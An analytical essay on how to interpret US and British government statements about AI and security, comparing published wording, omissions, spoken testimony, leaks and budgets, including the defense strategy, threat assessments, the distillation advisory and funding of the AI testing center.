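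Still, the ranking is a problem for people who study AI policy from published documents, because they rely on public words, which were the weakest of the three in Berlin. Private messages on current subjects become public only through leaks, and they can be much blunter. CNAS's *The 2025 National Security Strategy* (2025), a collection of comments from a Washington research center, notes reports that senior American officials told European governments to take over most of the continent's conventional defense by 2027. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) asks Europe for the same thing, but its passage on Europe gives no date.

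### A softer defense strategy

Most American statements about AI danger concern China, so changes in how Washington writes about China affect how to interpret them. In 2018 the first Trump administration put long-term competition with China and Russia at the top of the Pentagon's priorities, and in 2022 the Biden administration ranked competition with China first. In 2026 the Pentagon ranked China second, after the homeland, and stopped calling it a competitor. Without mentioning Taiwan, it wrote that it wanted "respectful relations" and did not aim to "strangle or humiliate" the Chinese.

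According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, American officials had already been giving such reassurances in private but had not put them in recent strategies. Because Beijing had already heard them, publishing them was an odd choice if the only aim was to reassure it. Publication makes more sense if the Pentagon also wanted to reach its own commanders or make the reassurances slightly harder to take back.

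Officials may have considered China less dangerous than their predecessors did. Or they may have been just as worried but kept quiet to protect President Donald Trump's trip to Beijing, which they expected in April but which took place in May. CSIS leans toward this explanation and suggests that the Pentagon wanted to leave his options open. Officials may also have been worried and meant the reassurance sincerely, because they thought China would be more likely to fight if it felt cornered.

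The department probably has not really changed its mind about Chinese military power, because parts of the strategy are still firm. The department calls China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century, and it still plans a "strong denial defense" along the chain of islands off the Chinese coast that includes Japan and Taiwan. Because the department had a motive to sound mild, these passages are better evidence of its views than the friendly ones. CSIS mentions in its longer study of the strategy that in March 2025 the Pentagon reportedly named China its "sole pacing threat," the rival against which it measures its own forces, in classified guidance that later leaked. But that guidance was ten months old when the strategy came out, and officials could have changed their minds in that time.

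A scholar at the China Institute of International Studies reached a similar conclusion, seeing a "significant softening" of American rhetoric but no sign that Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China in the region. Gannon's study found that a warmer tone toward a country tends to go with more official visits. But Trump had planned the visit before the Pentagon published the warmer language, so the visit may explain the tone.

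Protecting the trip probably doesn't fully explain the gentle wording, because other officials were less careful in the months before it. In March the intelligence agencies wrote that China aimed to displace the United States in AI. In April the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. The gentle wording may have been confined to military matters, or the government may not have been coordinating its message.

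What happens after the trip should be more revealing. If trade talks go badly and the Pentagon returns to calling China a competitor, even though the Chinese military hasn't changed, that would suggest the milder language was diplomatic. If officials have changed their minds, the milder language should outlast a quarrel, and their plans for the Pacific should change too.

Decisions about AI chips are harder to interpret. CNAS noted in December 2025 that the administration was loosening its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Officials could have done this because they no longer feared Chinese AI, because they still feared it but were trading chips for something else, or because they thought Chinese companies would become dependent on American suppliers. Records of what the American negotiators asked for in return would help distinguish these explanations.

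### A new name for a British institute

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of foreign and defense ministers. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

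A few days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. British ministers wanted good relations with the new administration, including on trade, so they had a strong reason to drop the word "safety", which the administration disliked. Their choice of Munich over London also suggests they had foreign listeners in mind.

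But ministers may have changed their minds about which dangers mattered most. Or the new name may only have described the institute's existing work more accurately, since its staff had tested from the start whether models could help with weapons and hacking. Kyle's assurance that the work would continue fits this last explanation, but it also fits a change made for Washington's benefit, because a minister who changed the name for that reason would probably still want to protect a laboratory he valued.

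A new name is weak evidence of what ministers believe, because it costs little more than new signs and stationery and they can reverse it. Suppose that, before the renaming, an observer thought there was a 30 percent chance that ministers had become less worried about AI escaping human control. If less worried ministers would have chosen the new name 60 percent of the time, and ministers who were still worried but needed American goodwill would have chosen it 50 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the observer's estimate should rise only to 34 percent.

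The institute's projects are better evidence of what ministers believe than its name. If ministers had stopped worrying about loss of control, its staff would probably have run fewer tests of whether models can act on their own or evade supervision. In July 2025 the institute also announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. This is evidence that ministers were still worried, though the staff may have wanted the fund more than the ministers did.

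Dropping the focus on bias is less useful as evidence of what ministers believed. They would have dropped it if they thought bias was unimportant, but also if they thought keeping it would annoy the Americans.

The date when the new name was first proposed might show why ministers chose it. If civil servants proposed it before the American election of November 2024, pleasing Trump's administration was probably not the original reason. If it first appears in briefings for meetings with the Americans, the aim was probably to please them. The institute's projects can't settle the question, because they would be the same whether the change was meant to please Washington or only to describe existing work.

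### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation, which is training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, but acknowledged that other developers use it legitimately.

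The agencies described in unusual detail which American models each company had copied and how it had hidden its requests, for example by spreading them across many accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reports that the agencies disputed the well-known claim that DeepSeek's training cost $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the data the company had taken from others. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI.

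Making this accusation carried risks for the agencies. The American companies have records of the requests and could contradict a false claim, and publishing the methods the agencies had detected showed the culprits which ones to abandon. But the companies had little reason to correct an exaggeration, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had complained of such copying in February and they gain if customers avoid cheap Chinese models. Allied governments couldn't inspect the records unless somebody shared them.

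The agencies probably believe that the copying happened. It is less certain how much they think it matters, because they had other reasons to publish. One was to influence foreign governments. TechRadar described an earlier State Department cable that told American diplomats to raise concerns about distillation with their foreign counterparts, and in September the agencies called for a response that included "allied nations." Another was commercial. In a press release that MeriTalk quoted, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, spoke of innovation "crucial to America's global competitiveness." According to The Next Web, advisories of this kind tend to appear shortly before governments discuss sanctions, so the agencies may also have been preparing for sanctions, or hoping that the threat of them would be enough.

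These purposes call for different descriptions of the danger. An official would stress how good the copied models are when persuading Congress to act, and how bad they are when persuading a foreign ministry not to buy them. Kratsios took the second approach in April, when he argued that companies relying on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the models they produce, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. If he was right, the copying threatens the American lead less than the word "core" suggests. An official can believe that the models are both impressive and unreliable, but a reader who sees only one of these claims should ask whom he was addressing.

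The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government, saying it was "likely" aware of the campaigns but not accusing it of directing them. An agency trying to frighten allies would have been tempted to claim more, so this restraint suggests that they were reporting what their evidence supported. The restraint could also have been diplomatic, since blaming six companies makes talks with Beijing easier than blaming the state would. If a classified version of the same judgment made a stronger claim, that would show the restraint was diplomatic.

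Later actions could show how seriously Washington takes the copying. After the April memo, Lawfare published doubts that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. An administration that thought the American lead was at stake would accept losses at home, for example by requiring American AI companies to verify the identity of every large customer, even if that lost them business. It would also let allied intelligence services check the underlying records. If the main aim was to help American companies sell their models abroad, diplomats would talk mostly about what to buy and very little about how to detect copying. If Washington dropped the accusation in exchange for Chinese trade concessions while the copying continued, it would seem to have valued the accusation mainly as leverage.

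## Wording aimed at presidents, legislatures and voters

The president can dismiss an American intelligence director, Congress sets her agencies' budgets, and voters elect both, so these readers can do her more harm than any foreign ministry. Dan Coats, a director in Donald Trump's first term, told the Senate in January 2019 that Iran was not then building a nuclear weapon and that North Korea was unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons. Trump responded on Twitter that intelligence officials should perhaps "go back to school." The agencies published no threat assessment in 2020, and that December Congress required them to publish one every year.

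The law still leaves the director a good deal of choice about which threats to include. Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2025 and 2026 editions, and each lacked a subject that her predecessors had covered for years.

### Climate change in 2025

The agencies had described climate change as a threat since at least 2009 but left it out in March 2025. Angus King of Maine pointed out at the Senate hearing that all 11 previous reports had covered it and asked "who made the decision" to drop it, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*. Gabbard answered that she and the agencies had focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats" and that being aware of the environment was "a given" for intelligence officers. She said she had not told anyone to avoid the subject.

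That denial may be accurate. Other federal agencies were removing climate data from their websites at the time, and drafters who had noticed this would not have needed an instruction to avoid the subject.

The agencies did not say that the danger had shrunk. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, points out that Germany published its own intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024 and Britain released a report on nature and security in early 2026. Sikorsky is a former intelligence officer who now runs a research center on climate and security, so she has a stake in the subject, but the dates are easy to check. They suggest that the omission reflects a change in leadership rather than in the evidence. But a change of president can't be the whole explanation, because in 2019, also under Trump, the agencies warned that climate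 hazards were "intensifying, threatening infrastructure, health, and water and food security."

Climate change was missing again in 2026, but the U.S. Intelligence Community still referred to some of its effects. It wrote that extreme weather would probably keep driving migration indirectly, especially from Central America. This White House wants warnings about migration, which may be why the reference to weather stayed in. The agencies also described Arctic shipping lanes as becoming "more accessible" without mentioning melting ice. That change is hard to explain without warming, so the agencies seem to have relied on a belief in warming that they did not state.

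Leaving a subject out of public documents may also change what an institution believes about it. Sikorsky reports that in 2025 Gabbard gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate, accusing it of a "political agenda" at odds with the president's priorities. With fewer analysts studying climate, the agencies may eventually leave it out of their public documents because nobody there has a view on it.

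### Elections and AI-made disinformation in 2026

The 2026 edition was the first since 2017 to omit foreign interference in American elections. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Gabbard whether she was saying there was no foreign threat to the midterms. She replied that the assessment "matches the prioritization of threats," according to The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment*. Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence about such a threat.

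She was referring to the priorities in the president's national security strategy, which puts the homeland first. That explains the order of the chapters better than it explains the gap. American voters live in the homeland, the midterms were less than eight months away, and the agencies described their report as covering threats "primarily during the next year." The report still included details such as the number of icebreakers in Russia's Arctic fleet, which it put at 42.

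The agencies' warnings about AI-made disinformation faded after 2024 and disappeared in the 2026 report. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to produce fake content, and at that year's hearing the CIA director, William Burns, described AI-generated videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Defense One found that in 2025 the agencies mentioned Russian deepfakes but not what Russia wanted from them. In the 2026 report the word "disinformation" appears once, in a list of Russia's methods short of open war that also includes sabotage and manipulating energy markets. The agencies defined generative AI as able to create "realistic video and audio" but did not mention anyone using it to deceive people, and they discussed terrorist propaganda without connecting it to AI.

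Readers could not tell from the report whether the agencies had stopped worrying. Later accounts of the agencies' secret work have made this much clearer. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) describes a classified assessment that the agencies completed in 2025. They concluded that Russia, Iran and China had each run influence campaigns during the 2024 presidential election, but that none had successfully interfered in it. The agencies already had these findings when they left the subject out of the report in March. In September 2026, officials told congressional staff that AI tools had allowed a wider range of groups to run such campaigns, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Two senior Democrats told reporters that another classified assessment, a month later, described efforts by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Matishak,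 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

The agencies still feared AI-made propaganda, despite the silence in March. The sources are anonymous officials and Democrats, and the Democrats gain from a story in which Moscow opposes their party. But the main finding matches what the agencies published after the 2020 and 2022 elections.

Failed campaigns may deserve a lower priority, which would be a reasonable argument for covering them briefly. Omitting them entirely is harder to justify, especially since the president did not treat foreign threats to elections as minor. In a televised address in mid-2026, he claimed that China's acquisition of 220 million American voter files might be "the largest compromise of election data in history." Such voter data is publicly accessible, and the documents the White House released revealed no new weaknesses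 in voting systems.

Warner's explanation was that the agencies were "no longer being allowed to speak honestly" about the threat. He cited no order to prove this, and the agencies kept briefing Congress in secret, though late. Voters lost the most, because officials had issued public statements about foreign influence in 2024, sometimes more than once a week, but by September 2026 planned no public warnings before the election. Gabbard had stepped down in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New US Director of National Intelligence to take over on Monday*, so the reluctance did not depend on her alone. *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that states and companies also reported getting less federal help against foreign influence. Cutting that help suggests that the administration gave the danger a lower priority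 than the analysts did.

### What Gabbard wrote and what she read aloud

On 18 March 2026 Gabbard's office published the opening statement she had prepared for the Senate. The version she read to senators that morning differed in two relevant places, and she gave the House a third version the next day.

| | Iran's nuclear program | China and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Before the war, Iran "was intending to try to recover" from earlier damage | Aims to displace the U.S. as leader by 2030 |
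| Written statement, Senate | "No efforts" to rebuild enrichment since the June 2025 strikes | Aims to displace the U.S. as leader by 2030 |
| Spoken statement, Senate | Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage | The most capable competitor, with no aim or date |
| Spoken statement, House | Iran "was trying to recover" and still intended to rebuild enrichment | Aims to displace the U.S. as leader by 2030 |

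The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and Trump had justified it by calling the nuclear threat imminent. Joe Kent, one of Gabbard's top aides, had resigned in protest the day before the hearing. Gabbard's own job seemed uncertain enough for reporters to ask about it, and the White House press secretary said that "to her knowledge" it was not in jeopardy, according to Talcott (2026), in *Gabbard's standing intact amid mixed signals on Iran*.

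In the exchange printed in Mediaite's *Senate Dem Calls Out Tulsi Gabbard in Blockbuster Hearing*, Warner cited the last paragraph on page six of Gabbard's written remarks and asked whether she had left it out because the president had spoken of an imminent threat. Gabbard said no, explaining that she had skipped some portions because she saw that "the time was running long." Warner replied that she had chosen to omit the parts that could contradict the president. When Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed her further, she acknowledged that the written remarks reflected the agencies' assessment, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. She would not say whether the threat had been imminent, saying that only the president could determine that.

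Her explanation can be checked by comparing the written and delivered statements. She did make cuts elsewhere, including the estimated membership of al-Qaeda and ISIS. But *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) replaces the 72-word paragraph Warner asked about with a new 45-word sentence, which saved about ten seconds. She also used the phrase "the IC assesses" some 30 times, compared with three in the written version, and this added more words than the missing paragraph contained. Near the end she discussed conflicts in Ethiopia and Sudan that the written statement did not mention.

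The House hearing is a better test, since Gabbard had a day to decide what to shorten. She restored the claim about China and 2030, so she probably had not dropped it to protect Trump's coming trip to Beijing. Lack of time is a good enough explanation for that omission. She still left out the finding that Iran had made no effort to rebuild, even though two senators had just made it the most famous sentence in the document. Instead she added that Iran still intended to rebuild. That is fair, and close to what the agencies wrote in the full assessment, but both the intention and the lack of effort matter in judging whether a threat is imminent, and she told the House only about the intention.

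The missing paragraph began by describing Iran's enrichment program as "obliterated," the president's own word for the result of the 2025 strikes. In the summer of 2025, a director who wanted to please him would have read that sentence aloud. By March 2026 the sentence had become awkward, because the president had started a war over the same program.

Gabbard made another small cut, which is harder to interpret. Her written statement contains the words "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.," and she left them out when she spoke to each chamber. She may have done so because an administration that promises American dominance in AI would dislike the thought. But the sentence makes more sense with a "not" in it, so she may only have been avoiding a typing error. Her warning about humans remaining in control of machines stayed in the written statement and both spoken versions.

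The framing of a statistic can change between the analysts' report and the director's speech. In the assessment, the agencies cited health data to report that deaths from synthetic opioids had fallen by nearly 30 percent in the year to September 2025. In the written testimony that ODNI released, the director said the fall took place "under President Trump's leadership," although about a third of that year had passed before he took office. A text becomes weaker evidence of what her analysts think as it becomes more of the director's own performance for the president's supporters and critics.

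### Securitization and the charge that agencies inflate threats

The pressure described so far makes officials leave dangers out, but critics more often accuse them of exaggerating. Securitization, a theory from international relations that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, describes what officials stand to gain from this. To securitize a subject is to present it as a security threat in order to justify exceptional measures. Officials tell an audience that something it values, usually the nation, may not survive. They then ask for powers that ordinary politics would refuse them, such as secrecy or freedom from the usual oversight. They succeed if the audience agrees, whether or not the danger is real.

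On this theory, a grave sentence about AI is partly a request for permission to act. It is evidence of what the writer wanted to be allowed to do, which they might have wanted even if they weren't frightened. Wæver warned in 1993 that states could use this method to expand their power without justification.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied securitization theory to 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They tagged passages with 30 labels and distinguished threat language, which names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, from risk language, which describes more diffuse future harms and recommends regulation and monitoring.

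Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a sharp contrast between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission referred to China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the labels in its report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. They conclude that security bodies tend to write about threats and civilian ones about risks. They also noticed that most of the threat texts dated from Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to separate the president's influence from the institution's.

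This fits the charge that security agencies frighten people for money, but it fits equally well with the fact that Congress had asked the commission to study national security, a subject that includes armed forces. An even higher share of "militarization" labels, 43.7 percent, came from a report by the Congressional Research Service, which gets no weapons money by alarming its readers. Counting labels can't show that the language is inflated. To show that, researchers would have to compare it with what its authors privately believed or with the actual danger.

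People outside government also gain from calling AI a security matter. Leicht lists several in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. Large AI developers could build ties with the government that newcomers could not match. Defense contractors could win decades-long contracts. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to control a strategic weapon than to regulate a commercial product. Leicht argues that their predictions could come true simply because others adjust to them.

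Writing in early 2025, he also thought the government was less interested than this talk implied. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defense budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits, though he could easily have presented it as a military victory. That evidence is weaker now, because Trump has since ordered rapid adoption of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the National Security Agency is reportedly considering security clearances for AI researchers who work on code-breaking. The clearances would be an exceptional measure in the theory's sense, but real discoveries came first, so a request for unusual powers does not prove that the danger has been exaggerated.

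In the 2026 assessment, officials dropped climate change and election interference. They also wrote that China's leaders had no present plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and that the phrase "adversary alignment" overstates how closely China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate. These choices do not fit the simplest version of the charge, that agencies exaggerate every threat because threats bring money.

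Officials seem to emphasize the dangers their most powerful readers want to hear about and play down the rest. The agencies projected that the missiles threatening the homeland would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, without breaking the figure down by country. The president was planning a national missile shield, the Golden Dome, and could use such a number. The projection may well be right, but the agencies had a reason to print it prominently either way, so its prominence is poor evidence of how worried they were.

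### Why an unwelcome claim deserves more weight

American courts normally exclude secondhand statements, but they admit some that damaged the person who made them, because a sensible person would not say such a thing without believing it. The same rule is useful for reading government documents, and a small model shows why.

Suppose an official decides whether to print a claim by adding three numbers, and prints it if the total is above zero. The first number reflects his own belief, and is h if he thinks the claim is true and −h if he thinks it is false. The second, r, is his reader's attitude, positive if the claim will please the reader and negative if it will annoy them. The third represents everything else, such as a lack of space or a colleague's objection, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

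If he believes the claim, he prints it with probability (1 + r + h)/2. If he doesn't, the probability is (1 + r − h)/2. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

L = (1 + r + h) / (1 + r − h)

As the reader becomes more hostile, r falls, and the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same amount. The bottom is smaller, so it loses a larger share of its value and the ratio rises. Hostility makes everyone less likely to print the claim, but the proportional drop is larger for people who don't believe it.

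The table uses h = 0.3 and starts from a 30 percent chance that the official believes the claim.

| The reader | Prints it if he believes it | Prints it if he doesn't | Ratio | Estimate if printed | Estimate if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to hear it (r = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Has no preference (r = 0) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 44% | 19% |
| Doesn't want to hear it (r = −0.5) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 63% | 22% |

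The last column applies to omissions. If an official leaves out a claim his reader would have welcomed, he probably doesn't believe it. Leaving out an unwelcome claim is much weaker evidence of disbelief, because even an official who believed it would usually have kept quiet. The silence on climate change after 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what analysts thought. By the same reasoning, the climate warning of 2019 is better evidence of belief than a similar one under Biden, who wanted to hear it. It loses some of that advantage if its drafters only carried over the previous year's wording.

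In March 2026 the written finding that Iran had made no effort to rebuild was unwelcome to the president, while the spoken version suited him. The written finding is therefore stronger evidence of what the agencies believed, and Gabbard's admission to Ossoff supports it. But the rule assumes that the author realized the finding would displease the president. If her staff included the paragraph without thinking about the war, his displeasure played no part in their decision, and the ratio would be nearer 1.9 than 4. The paragraph would still be decent evidence of what the staff thought, though not of anyone's courage.

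Readers can also easily misjudge an author's interests. The judgment that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 was convenient for a president about to visit Beijing, though it looks like a statement against interest for agencies that want larger budgets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, stressed in October that no country was trying to tamper with votes. That reassurance served Democrats, who feared that Trump would use a false story about foreign hacking to contest the results, even though it seemed to undercut their accusation that the administration had neglected election security. When Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption, they invited restrictions on their own research but also advertised what their models could do.

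A real admission in a document doesn't make the sentences around it equally credible. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a driver caught with cocaine in his car confessed to carrying it but told an investigator that it belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, because mixing a lie with damaging truths can make the lie more believable. Similarly, if an agency admits a minor fault in one AI system and then asks for money to counter a much larger Chinese program, the admission gives readers a reason to believe what it says about the fault, but not what it says about the Chinese program.

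The rule is also only a guide to sincerity, and sincere officials can be mistaken. On AI, it can help readers decide whose statements deserve attention. If an army office that has spent years on an AI targeting system tells Congress that the system confused ambulances with armored vehicles in tests, the office risks its own funding, so legislators can be fairly sure that it believes what it says. They should give less weight to the same criticism from an office developing a competing system.

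## Comparing stated priorities with budgets and programs

An army office that tells Congress its targeting system confused ambulances with armored vehicles is probably sincere, but the admission doesn't show whether the army will pay to fix the fault. That is why Logan and Friedman wanted readers to look at budgets. In the United States, AI spending is higher than stated priorities suggest in one case and lower in another. The Pentagon barely mentions AI in its 2026 defense strategy but spends heavily on it. Officials often call for testing advanced AI models, but the main civilian office for this testing gets about $10 million a year.

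### From a sentence to a budget line

If a government promises to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, a reader can find out which office is responsible, how much the president requested for the testing, how much Congress provided, how much the office spent, how many people it hired and whether it met its deadlines. A reader can't check a promise to lead the world in AI this way, because almost any spending would fit it.

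The request reflects what the president's staff wanted, while the appropriation, the sum Congress allows an agency to commit, reflects what legislators wanted. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the testing office, $1.85 billion. By Federal Budget IQ's count, that was $492 million more than Donald Trump requested, so treating the appropriation as the president's choice would greatly overstate the funding he wanted.

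An appropriation is also only permission to spend. The agency still has to sign contracts, which it may not pay for until years later, and hire people, so an office can have funding and still have unfilled positions.

A reader can also start from a large program and look for the official statement that explains it. If the reader can't find one, the government may have explained the program in a different document, or may be funding it for reasons it prefers not to publish.

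Strategies seldom help readers compare priorities with budgets or programs. Zenko's *U.S. National Security Strategy* lists at least 23 major reviews of foreign and security policy under Barack Obama and finds that they rarely discussed how spending would match the priorities. CSIS found hardly any numbers in the 2026 defense strategy apart from comparisons with the size of economies, and Defense One found nothing in it on the size and shape of the armed forces, which filled whole sections of earlier strategies.

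### One mention of AI and a new military command

The 2026 defense strategy mentions AI once, by Defense One's count, compared with four times in 2022 and twice in 2018. The drop does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon has lost interest.

The 2026 text mentions AI less often than the 2022 text partly because it is shorter. Defense One counted 61 mentions of allies in the 2026 text and 151 in the 2022 text, but found more per thousand words in the 2026 text. The 2022 text must therefore be more than 151/61, or about 2.5, times as long. At the 2022 rate, a text as short as the 2026 one would mention AI fewer than 1.7 times, so the decline after adjusting for length is less than one mention.

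The spending suggests the opposite. In June 2025 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, the first time it had given them a separate section of its budget. That is about 1.6 percent of the $831 billion proposed for the department that year. This request is the fairest to compare with the strategy because it was public before a draft of the strategy began circulating in September. The fiscal 2027 request came after the strategy, so the strategy might have caused any increase in it.

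The Pentagon has also kept creating programs and offices. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that in July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the top of the department. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine and improve military drone operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Two months later, the leaders of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt set near-term deadlines for the command in an internal memo, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

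Hegseth told senators, "It's AI-first with everything we do," according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. On 9 January, two weeks before the defense strategy came out, he had issued a separate AI strategy memo with slogans such as "speed wins." Repeating this in the defense strategy may have seemed unnecessary, so the low count probably reflects how topics were split between the two documents.

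Other subjects show the same mismatch. The defense strategy mentions the Golden Dome missile shield three times, though Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion. It mentions space twice, down from 41 times in 2022, although Trump created the Space Force and probably still cares about space.

The $13.4 billion is only a rough measure of spending on AI. About $9.4 billion of it was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, some of which contain little AI, and the total excludes AI software that the Pentagon buys as part of other programs. The request also shows what the Pentagon thinks AI can do for it or for its enemies, and the Pentagon might have requested the same amount even if it thought autonomous weapons were perfectly safe.

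Future word counts will be even harder to interpret. The White House says Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence." He now prefers "Super Intelligence." If the next defense strategy follows the order, a search for "AI" may find nothing, and a search for "superintelligence," which researchers use for systems far more capable than people, would find many passages about ordinary software.

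### Ten million dollars for testing

Trump called for testing advanced models in his AI Action Plan and in his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11. The Action Plan gives much of the civilian work to a small center inside NIST. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more toward national security and foreign AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

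Congress provided $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $10 million was a maximum, because Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million of it on the center. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked for more money and described the $10 million as "allocated," which makes it sound more certain than it was.

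The center also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants the center to grow, therefore puts the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that doing everything the Action Plan assigns to the center would cost $84 million a year. In November 2026, a month into the new fiscal year, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

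The table compares other sums with that $10 million.

| Budget or proposal | Amount | Multiple of the center's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The president's request for the center, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 2.7 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | about $80 million | 8 |
| IFP's estimate of what the center needs | $84 million | 8.4 |
| Federal money for AI in scientific research | over $5 billion | over 500 |
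| The Pentagon's autonomy request, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1,340 |
| The whole Pentagon, fiscal 2026 | $831 billion | 83,100 |

The $5 billion is for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led effort to speed up research with AI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that it covers 278 projects. The average project therefore gets about $18 million, more than the testing center gets in a year, though the comparison may exaggerate the difference because the projects may run for several years. The $5 billion also doesn't show that the administration was generous to science in general, since Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said on the day of the announcement that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

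The gap with Britain is wider than eight to one after adjusting for the size of the two governments. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press's, because American federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so a British budget of $80 million would correspond to a little over $300 million in the United States. IFP may have used a larger British budget or a narrower measure of British spending. By either estimate, the center would need at least 30 times its current funding to match Britain as a share of government spending.

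IFP's cost model also gives a rough idea of how many people these budgets can support. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, adds 10 percent for overhead, and then adds 18 percent for outside contracts and computing. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people, $27 million for 59 and $84 million for 185. Britain's $80 million would pay for about 176, or more if British salaries are lower.

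The center has struggled to keep its leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. By then the center had stopped publishing its test results, and Congress had been asking why since August.

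The center's decline could mean that the White House cares little about testing, or that it has begun to care a lot and wants the center's best people close at hand and its findings out of the newspapers. The Associated Press quoted critics who feared political interference, but it also reported the view that closer ties to the president could bring the center more money. The second explanation will look more likely if the administration replaces the officials it takes and lets the center hire.

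The center's budget also leaves out much of the testing that government and industry do. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center under a research agreement. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone make useful or harmful materials. Scale tested about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognized as potentially dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. That choice is evidence that officials were worried about people misusing AI, but it doesn't appear in the center's budget.

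### Eleven deadlines

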